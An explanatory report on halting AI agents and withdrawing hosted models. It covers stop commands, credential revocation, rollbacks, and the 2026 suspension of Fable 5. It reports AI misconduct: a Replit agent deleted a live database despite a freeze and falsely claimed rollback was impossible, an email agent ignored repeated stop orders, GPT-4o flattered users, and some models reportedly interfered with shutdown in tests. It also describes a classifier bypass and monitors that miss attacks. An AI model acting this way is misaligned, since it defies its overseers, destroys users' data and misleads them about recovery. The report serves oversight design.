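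Much depends on that ranking and on the monitors. The first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring detects something, so the deadline doesn't apply to activity it misses. OpenAI's staff did not know about the breach while it was happening, and a deadline for responding to alerts would not have helped them without an alert. The 30-minute alert is also a target, and a person still has to carry out the pause.

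OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It therefore limits the requirement to evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covers all tool use.

Stopping late was also expensive. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after the breach. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

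### When a stop is worth its cost

Staff with 30 minutes to decide have to weigh a harm that may not happen against a cost that certainly will. A simple rule is to stop when

probability that the fault is real × size of the harm × share still preventable > cost of stopping.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and an alarm suggests that the agent has started paying forged invoices. Alarms like this one have been right one time in twenty. If this one is right, the company will lose $10 million by the evening, and stopping now would prevent 60% of that. Halting all payments for the day costs $200,000 in penalties and lost discounts. The expected saving is

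5% × $10 million × 60% = $300,000,

which is more than the cost, so the company should stop.

Now suppose the managers discuss the alarm for two hours and learn nothing new. The agent has kept paying during that time, so a stop would now prevent only 30% of the loss. The probability is still 5%, so the expected saving has fallen to $150,000, which is less than the cost of stopping. Someone who saw only these later figures would conclude that carrying on was reasonable, and would miss that the delay had made it so.

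Under this rule, a stop is justified when the probability that the fault is real is at least the cost of stopping divided by the preventable harm. That threshold is 3.3% when the alarm sounds and 6.7% two hours later, so anyone who waits until the fault is more likely real than not will wait far too long.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if people use the time to check whether the fault is real. The next table assumes that a two-hour check always gives the right answer. It also includes a brief pause costing $10,000, during which the agent makes no payments and the preventable share stays at 60%.

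| Choice | Expected loss, including the cost of stopping |
|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | $500,000 |
| Stop for the day at once | $400,000 |
| Check while the agent keeps paying, then stop if the fault is real | $360,000 |
| Pause, check, then stop for the day only if the fault is real | $220,000 |

Checking first does slightly better than stopping at once, because it avoids the $200,000 cost in the 19 out of 20 cases when the alarm is false. But real checks can be wrong, as the one by OpenAI's staff was on 27 June. If the check in this example missed more than about 29% of real faults, stopping at once would be better.

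The pause does best by a wide margin because the loss does not grow while people investigate. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's procedure. The company applies the same idea to long tasks that its models carry out for users, and describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. The advantage disappears if pausing is expensive or dangerous, as it would be in the middle of a chemical process.

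The inputs are rough, and halving either the probability or the size of the harm would reverse the original decision to stop. Both are guesses for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. An organisation can at least work out in advance what a stop would cost and how quickly the share of harm that a stop could prevent would shrink, so that staff need to judge only the probability when an alarm sounds.

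The calculation also assumes that whoever decides counts the whole harm. If the wholesaler expected its bank to refund four-fifths of any loss, it would count only $2 million. Its expected saving from stopping the agent would then be $60,000, and it would let the agent keep paying. OpenAI would have borne the cost of stopping the test in June, while much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. This is a reason not to let the team whose work would stop set the threshold alone.

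### Who has to prove the case

When nobody can prove in time whether it is safe to continue, the outcome depends on the default. On Victorian railways, the default was to stop. The guard of a stalled train protected it by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez consulted, the absence of any further signal counted as a danger signal.

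Aviation regulators have done much the same. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. It still acted two days after China and later than the other main regulators. The aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months, and each one needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

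Placing the burden of proof on those who want to continue can do great damage when the stop is broad and long. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

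An unexplained alarm can reasonably justify a short pause, but a stop should require more evidence the longer it lasts and the more people it affects. Perez similarly proposes that government emergency orders expire unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. The grounding of the 737 MAX was a reasonable exception, because another failure could have killed everyone on board and airlines had other aircraft to fly.

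The proposed chips would run only with a valid licence, so the operator would always bear the burden of getting permission renewed. If officials were absent or could not decide, the licence would lapse and computing would stop. Perez notes that the chips' effectiveness would depend on who renews the licence and on what evidence. They would provide no protection if an official renewed every licence automatically.

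### The price of false alarms

Any rule that justifies stopping at a probability of 5% will produce mostly unnecessary stops. If the wholesaler follows it, 19 stops in 20 will be unnecessary, even though each was the right decision on the evidence available. Managers who judge staff by the outcome of each stop will blame them for most of their good decisions, and staff will learn to wait longer before stopping the system.

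Frequent false alarms also weaken the case for acting on the next one. If only 3% of the wholesaler's alarms were real, stopping for the day would save an expected $180,000, less than the stop would cost. The $10,000 pause would still be worthwhile if only one alarm in 500 were real. But after so many false alarms, staff may dismiss the real one as quickly as staff at La Porte explained away the high pressure.

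Hiding a stop switch is a poor way to prevent its misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

Railways have kept the passenger alarm but reduced the harm a false alarm can do. One British operator recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. On current trains, an alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that passengers can get off safely.

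This filter works only if the people who raise the alarm know that someone has received it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez observes that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers so. The benefits office could make the same mistake by not replying to a claimant who reports a false answer, and the claimant may well not report the next one.

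## Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

Some of an AI agent's work may continue after someone presses stop. A model generates the agent's decisions, but other software carries them out, sometimes on computers that belong to someone else. Any harm the agent is causing can continue until the stop command reaches the model and all of that software.

### An inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), asked an agent to go through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate a computer and take instructions by chat. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox held more text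 than the model could process at once. This triggered compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost in the process.

Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

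OpenClaw already had a working stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Her messages contained other words, so the software probably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger an abort. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages, but a message such as "leave my email alone" would still not trigger an abort.

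PC Gamer raises the possibility that the episode never happened. The evidence that it did is Yue's own account and screenshot, though the changes to OpenClaw fit that account closely.

If the screenshot is complete, Yue needed about a minute to go from asking what was happening to ordering a stop. Actually stopping the agent took at least two more minutes, plus the run to the computer. The delay mattered because each new command removed more mail. The damage may still have been reversible, since the agent's commands referred to trashing messages and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

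### What carries on after the stop

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is paying a batch of 20 invoices when a manager realises that some are forged. Cutting off the model's current output is easy, because at that point the model is only producing text, which can't make a payment by itself.

The text may contain tool calls, though, which are requests for other software to do something such as make a payment. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes the current default handling of an ordinary message that arrives while calls are running. If the calls run one after another, the current one finishes, the software skips the rest, and the model reads the message before choosing its next step. If they run in parallel, the software skips none of them. A message that arrives during the sixth of 20 sequential payments would therefore prevent the remaining 14, but it would prevent none if all 20 had started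 together. The message also has no delivery deadline, so it can wait behind a slow tool for several minutes.

A proper stop command bypasses the model, aborts the task and then reports the outcome. It may still miss programs that the agent has started in the background. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to end these with a second command. A user who no longer trusts the agent would have to either rely on it again or find the program on the machine and end it manually.

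An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five of these sub-agents active at a time, and they can start their own, down to five levels. Typing the stop command in the original chat stops the agent and all the sub-agents below it. But one of the abort functions that other programs can call stops only the parent agent unless the caller names a particular task, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. Claude Code has one key combination to cancel the current output and another, pressed twice within three seconds, to end background sub-agents.

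A stopped sub-agent can start again without a person restarting it. When OpenClaw's central process restarts, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, even if someone had forcibly ended that process. This is useful after a power cut, but it could also restart agents that a person meant to stop by killing the process. OpenClaw stops resuming a sub-agent that needs recovery repeatedly within a short time. On Cloudflare's platform, a forced stop ends a sub-agent immediately but keeps its stored data. The next call to the sub-agent starts it again, and a parent agent that is still running could make that call.

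If a manager at a wholesaler stops an AI agent while it is making payments, the bank may already have accepted several of them. Under a draft of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, the wholesaler's software can ask the bank's software to cancel a request. The bank's software may ignore this if it cannot cancel the work or has already finished it, which can happen before the cancellation arrives. Cancelling a task given to another agent has the same limits. Redpanda's documentation for *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes cancellation as "cooperative" and warns that the agent may already have finished. To get the money back, the manager has to ask the bank to recall the payments.

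The passengers at Holland Park had no way to know that their alarm had worked, and someone who presses a stop button can be just as unsure. OpenClaw's stop command now reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and it treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. The manager needs that report to know what still has to be stopped.

### Instructions inside the model and blocks outside it

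In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database after its user had forbidden any changes. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze". By SaaStr's account, he repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

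The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it. Preview, testing and production shared one database, so an agent working on a draft could reach live data. Lemkin found out about the deletion only afterward, too late for a stop button to help.

Lemkin did have time to undo the damage, but the agent falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin recovered the data, but SaaStr writes that the false answer nearly prevented this. After a fault, people should check the platform's documentation or ask its staff what they can restore, rather than rely on the agent's answer. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, though its data was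 real, and puts Lemkin's loss at about 100 hours of work.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including one-click restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The most important change was separating the development database from the live one, which Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. An agent confined to the development database could therefore ignore all eleven warnings without touching live data. SaaStr still doubts that the planning mode amounts to an enforceable freeze, because it does not restrain an agent in its normal mode.

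Both Lemkin and Yue had given clear orders. But a written order is only part of the text that shapes a model's next output. Compaction can drop the order, other text can outweigh it, and a message sent during a task may arrive after the action it was meant to prevent. With a block outside the model, ordinary software checks each action and refuses the forbidden ones, whatever the model produces. If Yue had given her agent permission to read her mail but not to change it, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them.

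TechTarget recommends keeping the kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop for this reason. It also claims that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so, which is too strong, since an agent followed Yue's instruction for weeks on her test inbox. But an override has to work when the usual behaviour breaks down, and some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests.

An international AI safety meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026 led to a broader statement of the requirement, called interruptibility. People must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls for doing so. Developers are to build these controls as system privileges outside the model. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its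 effects. Current systems cannot fully meet the "at any point" requirement. Nobody can interrupt a payment that the bank has completed, for example, so the principle depends heavily on people being able to reverse actions.

Blocks imposed from outside the agent can miss some actions. PocketOS's agent used a stray access token, so blocking its usual tools might not have prevented the deletion. The connection between the switch and the agent can also fail. TechTarget suggests that an agent enter a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controls, so that a network fault cannot leave it running unsupervised.

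### Choosing an intervention

The main options differ in how quickly they work and what they leave behind. The table gives typical results, which vary with the software.

| Intervention | When it takes effect | Work lost | What it leaves unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Usually after the current step | Little | The rest of the task, which waits; outside requests continue |
| Redirect it with a message | When the model next reads its messages | Only the steps it drops | Calls already running, and any step for which the model misreads the message |
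| Block one tool | The next time the agent tries to use that tool | Steps that need the tool | The danger remains if the agent has another route to the same result |
| Revoke credentials | The next time a service checks them | All steps that need those services | Requests already accepted, and sets of changes only partly made |
| End the process | Almost at once on that machine | Anything not saved | Half-made changes, and programs or sub-agents running elsewhere |

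Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that an agent uses to prove it may use a service. Revoking them is especially useful when nobody knows where all of an agent's processes are running, because the block applies at the services those processes need. Revocation can take time to work, because some services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired, not whether the issuer has revoked it. If tokens last an hour, an agent that received one just before the revocation can keep working for nearly an hour and, at 30 changes a minute, make up to 1,800 more changes. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to 150, but the agent would need a new token twelve times an hour.

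Revoking a credential also stops any other program that uses it. If the wholesaler's payroll system shared the agent's bank login, a manager might hesitate to revoke it the day before payday. If each agent has its own credential, a manager can revoke it without stopping other programs.

Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch combines several of these measures, including blocking credentials. "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," the company told customers, according to Axios, which cites no independent test of the claim. The claim seems plausible for credentials that the product manages, but much less so for a credential like the stray token in the PocketOS case.

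Someone or something also has to trigger the switch. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, according to Axios. Such a system can only stop problems that its monitor detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten.

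#### A control that costs less to use

People may avoid stopping an agent if doing so destroys hours of work. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that users therefore need a third option between shutting a system down and letting it run. For example, cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close to a truck and trigger its automatic brake assistant when the driver does not want to brake, so some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes with a signal.

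Herrmann grades interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. Pausing a self-parking car while children pass is at the lowest level, taking the wheel is at the second, and changing several linked processes at once while watching for side effects is at the highest. The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann did not test them on users. Still, the ranking is consistent with the wholesaler's calculation, in which a brief pause was worth using on far weaker evidence than a full stop.

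Automatic resumption suits interruptions with a temporary cause, such as children passing by. It works poorly when an agent has started paying forged invoices and nobody knows why, because the fault will still be there when the timer runs out. For an unexplained fault, the pause should be just as easy to start but should last until a person ends it.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. If the wholesaler copies its records every six hours, an agent that wipes them destroys at most six hours of work, and three on average. Backups work well against deletion, which people notice quickly. But if the agent alters records without anyone noticing for ten days, and the company keeps only a week of copies, every copy contains the error. The company has to keep copies for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed. It also has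 to store them where the agent's credentials don't give it access, and practise restoring them.

Delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the loss before the delay runs out. Railway's 48 hours would be ample for a deletion on a Tuesday, but if an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A small firm without weekend staff needs at least three days, and more over a public holiday. Delay can also help with other actions, such as payments and emails that wait in an outgoing queue for an hour. Restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure of information in an email that has already been sent.

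In a trial run, the agent lists the changes it would make without making any of them. Yue had asked for this, but only through an instruction to the agent. A stronger version gives the agent no power to delete, shows the user the list, and has separate software delete only the items the user approves. The list should stay fixed after approval, because otherwise the agent could add items the user never approved. Before deleting anything, the software should also check that nothing has changed since the list was made, such as an email on the list receiving a reply.

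Human approval is worth the time it takes when an action cannot be undone, delayed or usefully rehearsed. If the wholesaler's agent takes 400 actions a day, approving all of them at one minute each would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the approver would soon develop approval fatigue. If 12 of those actions are irreversible, an approver who reviews only those can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour.

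The rule for classifying actions as irreversible should be kept outside the model, and it has to account for how the agent performs an action as well as what the action is. At Railway, the same deletion was once reversible through the website but permanent through the programming interface. The rule also has to account for sequences of actions. An agent might change a supplier's bank details, which anyone can change back, and then make a routine payment to the new account. Checking each step separately could let both through, so the person approving the payment needs to see that the account number recently changed.

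## Withdrawing a model or feature from its users

Stopping one agent protects one customer, but if the fault lies in the underlying model, every other customer remains exposed until someone changes or withdraws that model. This is usually possible because most AI products are hosted, meaning the model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, and whoever runs those computers can stop responding to users' requests.

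### How to disable a hosted model

A request typically carries the user's text, the name of a model and a credential that identifies the account. The provider's software checks the credential, selects which version of the model will answer, and adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The provider can intervene at each step.

The lightest intervention is to rewrite the system prompt, which changes how the same model behaves. The developer can also switch off one feature and leave the rest running, as xAI did when it restricted the image tool of its chatbot, Grok. A rollback redirects everyone's requests to an earlier version of the model, which the provider must have kept and be able to load onto enough machines to handle the traffic. The provider can also refuse all requests from an account or region, or for a whole product.

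A provider needs information about its users to refuse only some of them. It knows which account sent a request and can roughly infer the country from the network address, but neither reveals the user's citizenship. A full withdrawal has to cover every service that sells the model, so other companies may also have to act. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own.

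### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, some BBC readers received an iPhone alert falsely claiming that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple's AI software had written the alert as a summary of BBC headlines. It appeared to come from the BBC's own app, although the BBC had never reported the claim.

The BBC complained to Apple in mid-December. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to clarify that AI had written the summaries. Publishers and press groups objected that this was not enough, because a false headline is still false when labelled. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple announced it would suspend the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

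Brome (2025) reported in *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* that the suspension first reached developers in a test version of the iPhone software on 16 January 2025. Other users got it with the public release, iOS 18.3, on 27 January. Willison (2024) understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple could not stop them by refusing requests at a server. Because Apple made the change through a software update, a phone could keep producing summaries until its owner installed the update or turned the feature off.

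### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had much more direct control over ChatGPT. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched the reaction over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

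Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces his post.

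The first warning had come before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy, its term for the flattery, and the results of its other tests looked good. It released the update despite the testers' doubts, a decision it now calls wrong.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. That day it also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests on subjects such as hacking and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

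Fable 5 was withdrawn because of a way around those safeguards, not because of false output. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had tested the model and found prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The events that followed took about a day.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, describes the bypass to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |
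| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service posts that it is revoking access for all users, at Anthropic's request |
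| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

The account of Jassy's call comes from Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), and the time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserve the two status notices, whose times appear to be in UTC. The remaining times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

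The account of a 90-minute deadline comes from sources close to Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also reports the deadline but doesn't say when the 90 minutes began. If Axios's timing is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running, and the written order came nearly three hours later. That order threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Herrera and Nolan.

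#### Why everyone lost access

The order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Filtering by network address would have missed a Canadian engineer in Seattle and blocked an American on holiday in Toronto. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

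Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that nobody had previously used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, as it has done for advanced chips. But a hosted model's trained parameters never leave the company's servers, and it is far from clear that answering a question over the internet counts as an export.

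#### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made the government's case publicly. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

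Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only known, minor vulnerabilities. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so withdrawing a model over a narrow one would set a standard that would halt all new releases.

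The two sides were partly applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls based on added risk from controls based on capability. Under the first, a government asks whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify controls, even if other available tools also have it. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late.

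If added risk is the test, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this bypass. Anthropic has an interest in the comparisons it made, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the response was disproportionate. But the comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers extracted, and officials could reasonably worry that a wider bypass would give users access to abilities that weaker models lack. That worry justifies a short suspension more easily than a long one. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement, and the suspension continued for another two weeks.

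#### The return

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners" while Fable 5 stayed suspended (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). This sequence makes sense because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

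The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return to the cloud services as soon as possible. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

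### Where the time went

The table divides each withdrawal at the decision to withdraw.

| | Apple's summaries | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | The BBC and other publishers | Expert testers, then users | Amazon |
| Who decided | Apple | OpenAI | The US government |
| First warning to decision | About five weeks | More than four days | About a day |
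| Decision to effect | 11 days, and longer on phones without the update | About 24 hours | Under five hours |

The BBC could prove within minutes that the headline was false, but it had no power over the feature, and Apple, which did, took weeks to answer. OpenAI employed both the people who sensed the fault and those who could stop the release, but it gave more weight to its measurements, none of which covered the fault.

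In June 2026 the company with technical control disagreed with the officials who had legal authority. Hours of persuasion on Friday failed, but both models were offline less than five hours after the order arrived. The threat of penalties produced that speed. A fast withdrawal can still be mistaken, and the evidence here was more disputed than in either of the other cases.

A provider can refuse requests within hours. Rollbacks and updates take longer, because a rollback has to move everyone to a version that can handle the load and an update has to reach each phone. OpenAI's change to the system prompt is a useful model for slow withdrawals because it reduced the harm while the rollback was still at least a day from completion.

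None of the three companies could have withdrawn its product in time to prevent the first harm. A false alert misleads people as soon as they read it, so withdrawal protects only later readers, but it can still prevent a lot of harm. If Apple's feature had produced 100 seriously false headlines a day across all phones, switching it off on the day of the BBC's complaint would have prevented about 4,500 of them by the time iOS 18.3 came out.

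### What users lose

The suspension of Fable 5 let researchers measure how losing a model affects its users. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension order. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the changes they proposed to shared code on GitHub named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

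Hua compared changes in the group's results with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposals merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may be zero. The group didn't slow down during the suspension, when each member made 5.0 proposals a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

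For these developers, the fallback seems to have been good enough. But the measure is not very sensitive to a loss. More than 90% of the group's proposals were merged within a week even before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample from the study, authors had merged 95% of the proposals themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval. Three days is also too short for people to reorganise their work around a model, and a company that had used one for a year might have much more to rebuild.

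Evidence from an earlier, longer interruption supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined the work of Italian GitHub users after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. It found no significant overall change in quantity or quality, and less experienced programmers even improved. The study covered only the immediate aftermath, and the models were much weaker than today's.

People who look for security flaws may lose more. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, helped the Firefox browser team fix 271 bugs in a single release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, benefited from that work, and Krikorian is its chief technology officer. Allied governments were also using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The cutoff prompted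 Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, to warn that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

#### Falling back to another model

When a model is withdrawn, a person can choose another from a menu, but a program that requests the model by name gets an error. In a notice copied by Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests to AI models, reported on 13 June that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Customers can avoid such failures by naming a second model in advance for the program to use when the first does not respond.

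The substitute needs testing before anyone depends on it. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and an older version can bring back old mistakes. If the developer rolled the benefits office's assistant back to a version trained before parliament repealed the regulation on inheritances, the clerk's error could return with it. The office could have the substitute write 100 of its 10,000 daily chat answers all year round, to learn how often it is wrong before relying on it for everything.

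Handing the work back to people is harder. If a question takes six minutes to answer, answering 10,000 a day would take 125 people working eight hours each. An office that has replaced its telephone staff with an assistant cannot find that many people overnight, so it has to decide beforehand which questions to answer first. Claimants close to eviction could go to a person, while general enquiries wait.

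#### Losing the skill to work without AI

People may also do the work less well than they did before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall, but loss of practice is a plausible cause.

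Staff who can no longer do a job themselves are worse at noticing when an AI system does it badly, and their managers will be slower to switch it off. Regular practice is the obvious remedy. For example, if each clerk in an office wrote two letters a week without the AI assistant, the office would preserve some of the skill and find out how long the work takes by hand.

### Evidence for a restart

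Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, demanded that Apple keep its news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. No test can establish that. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the highest error rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

3/n.

A run of 3,000 correct summaries would show only that the error rate was probably below one in 1,000. At a million summaries a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 false ones daily. Whoever approves a restart has to choose a tolerable error rate and test enough cases to show that the system meets it.

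Apple restored the feature in a test version of its software in July 2025, about six months after suspending it. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose whether to turn it on and that Apple said it had made improvements. Only the news category had a warning in red, quoted by AppleInsider: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The warning is accurate, but readers who have to open every article to verify its summary gain little from having one.

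Anthropic offered a measurement. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. For a determined attacker, that figure is less reassuring than it looks. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Anthropic says the little that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, the content of the failures matters more than their number. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

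The government's AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This supports the restart but does not explain why the model was too dangerous to offer on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June.

Agreed criteria would make withdrawal decisions easier to explain. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that scores a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale will help only if governments accept it and tie scores to consequences. Otherwise, the next dispute could run much like the one in June. Perez observes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were restored in steps tied to evidence, and that current laws on stopping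 AI barely address restoration.

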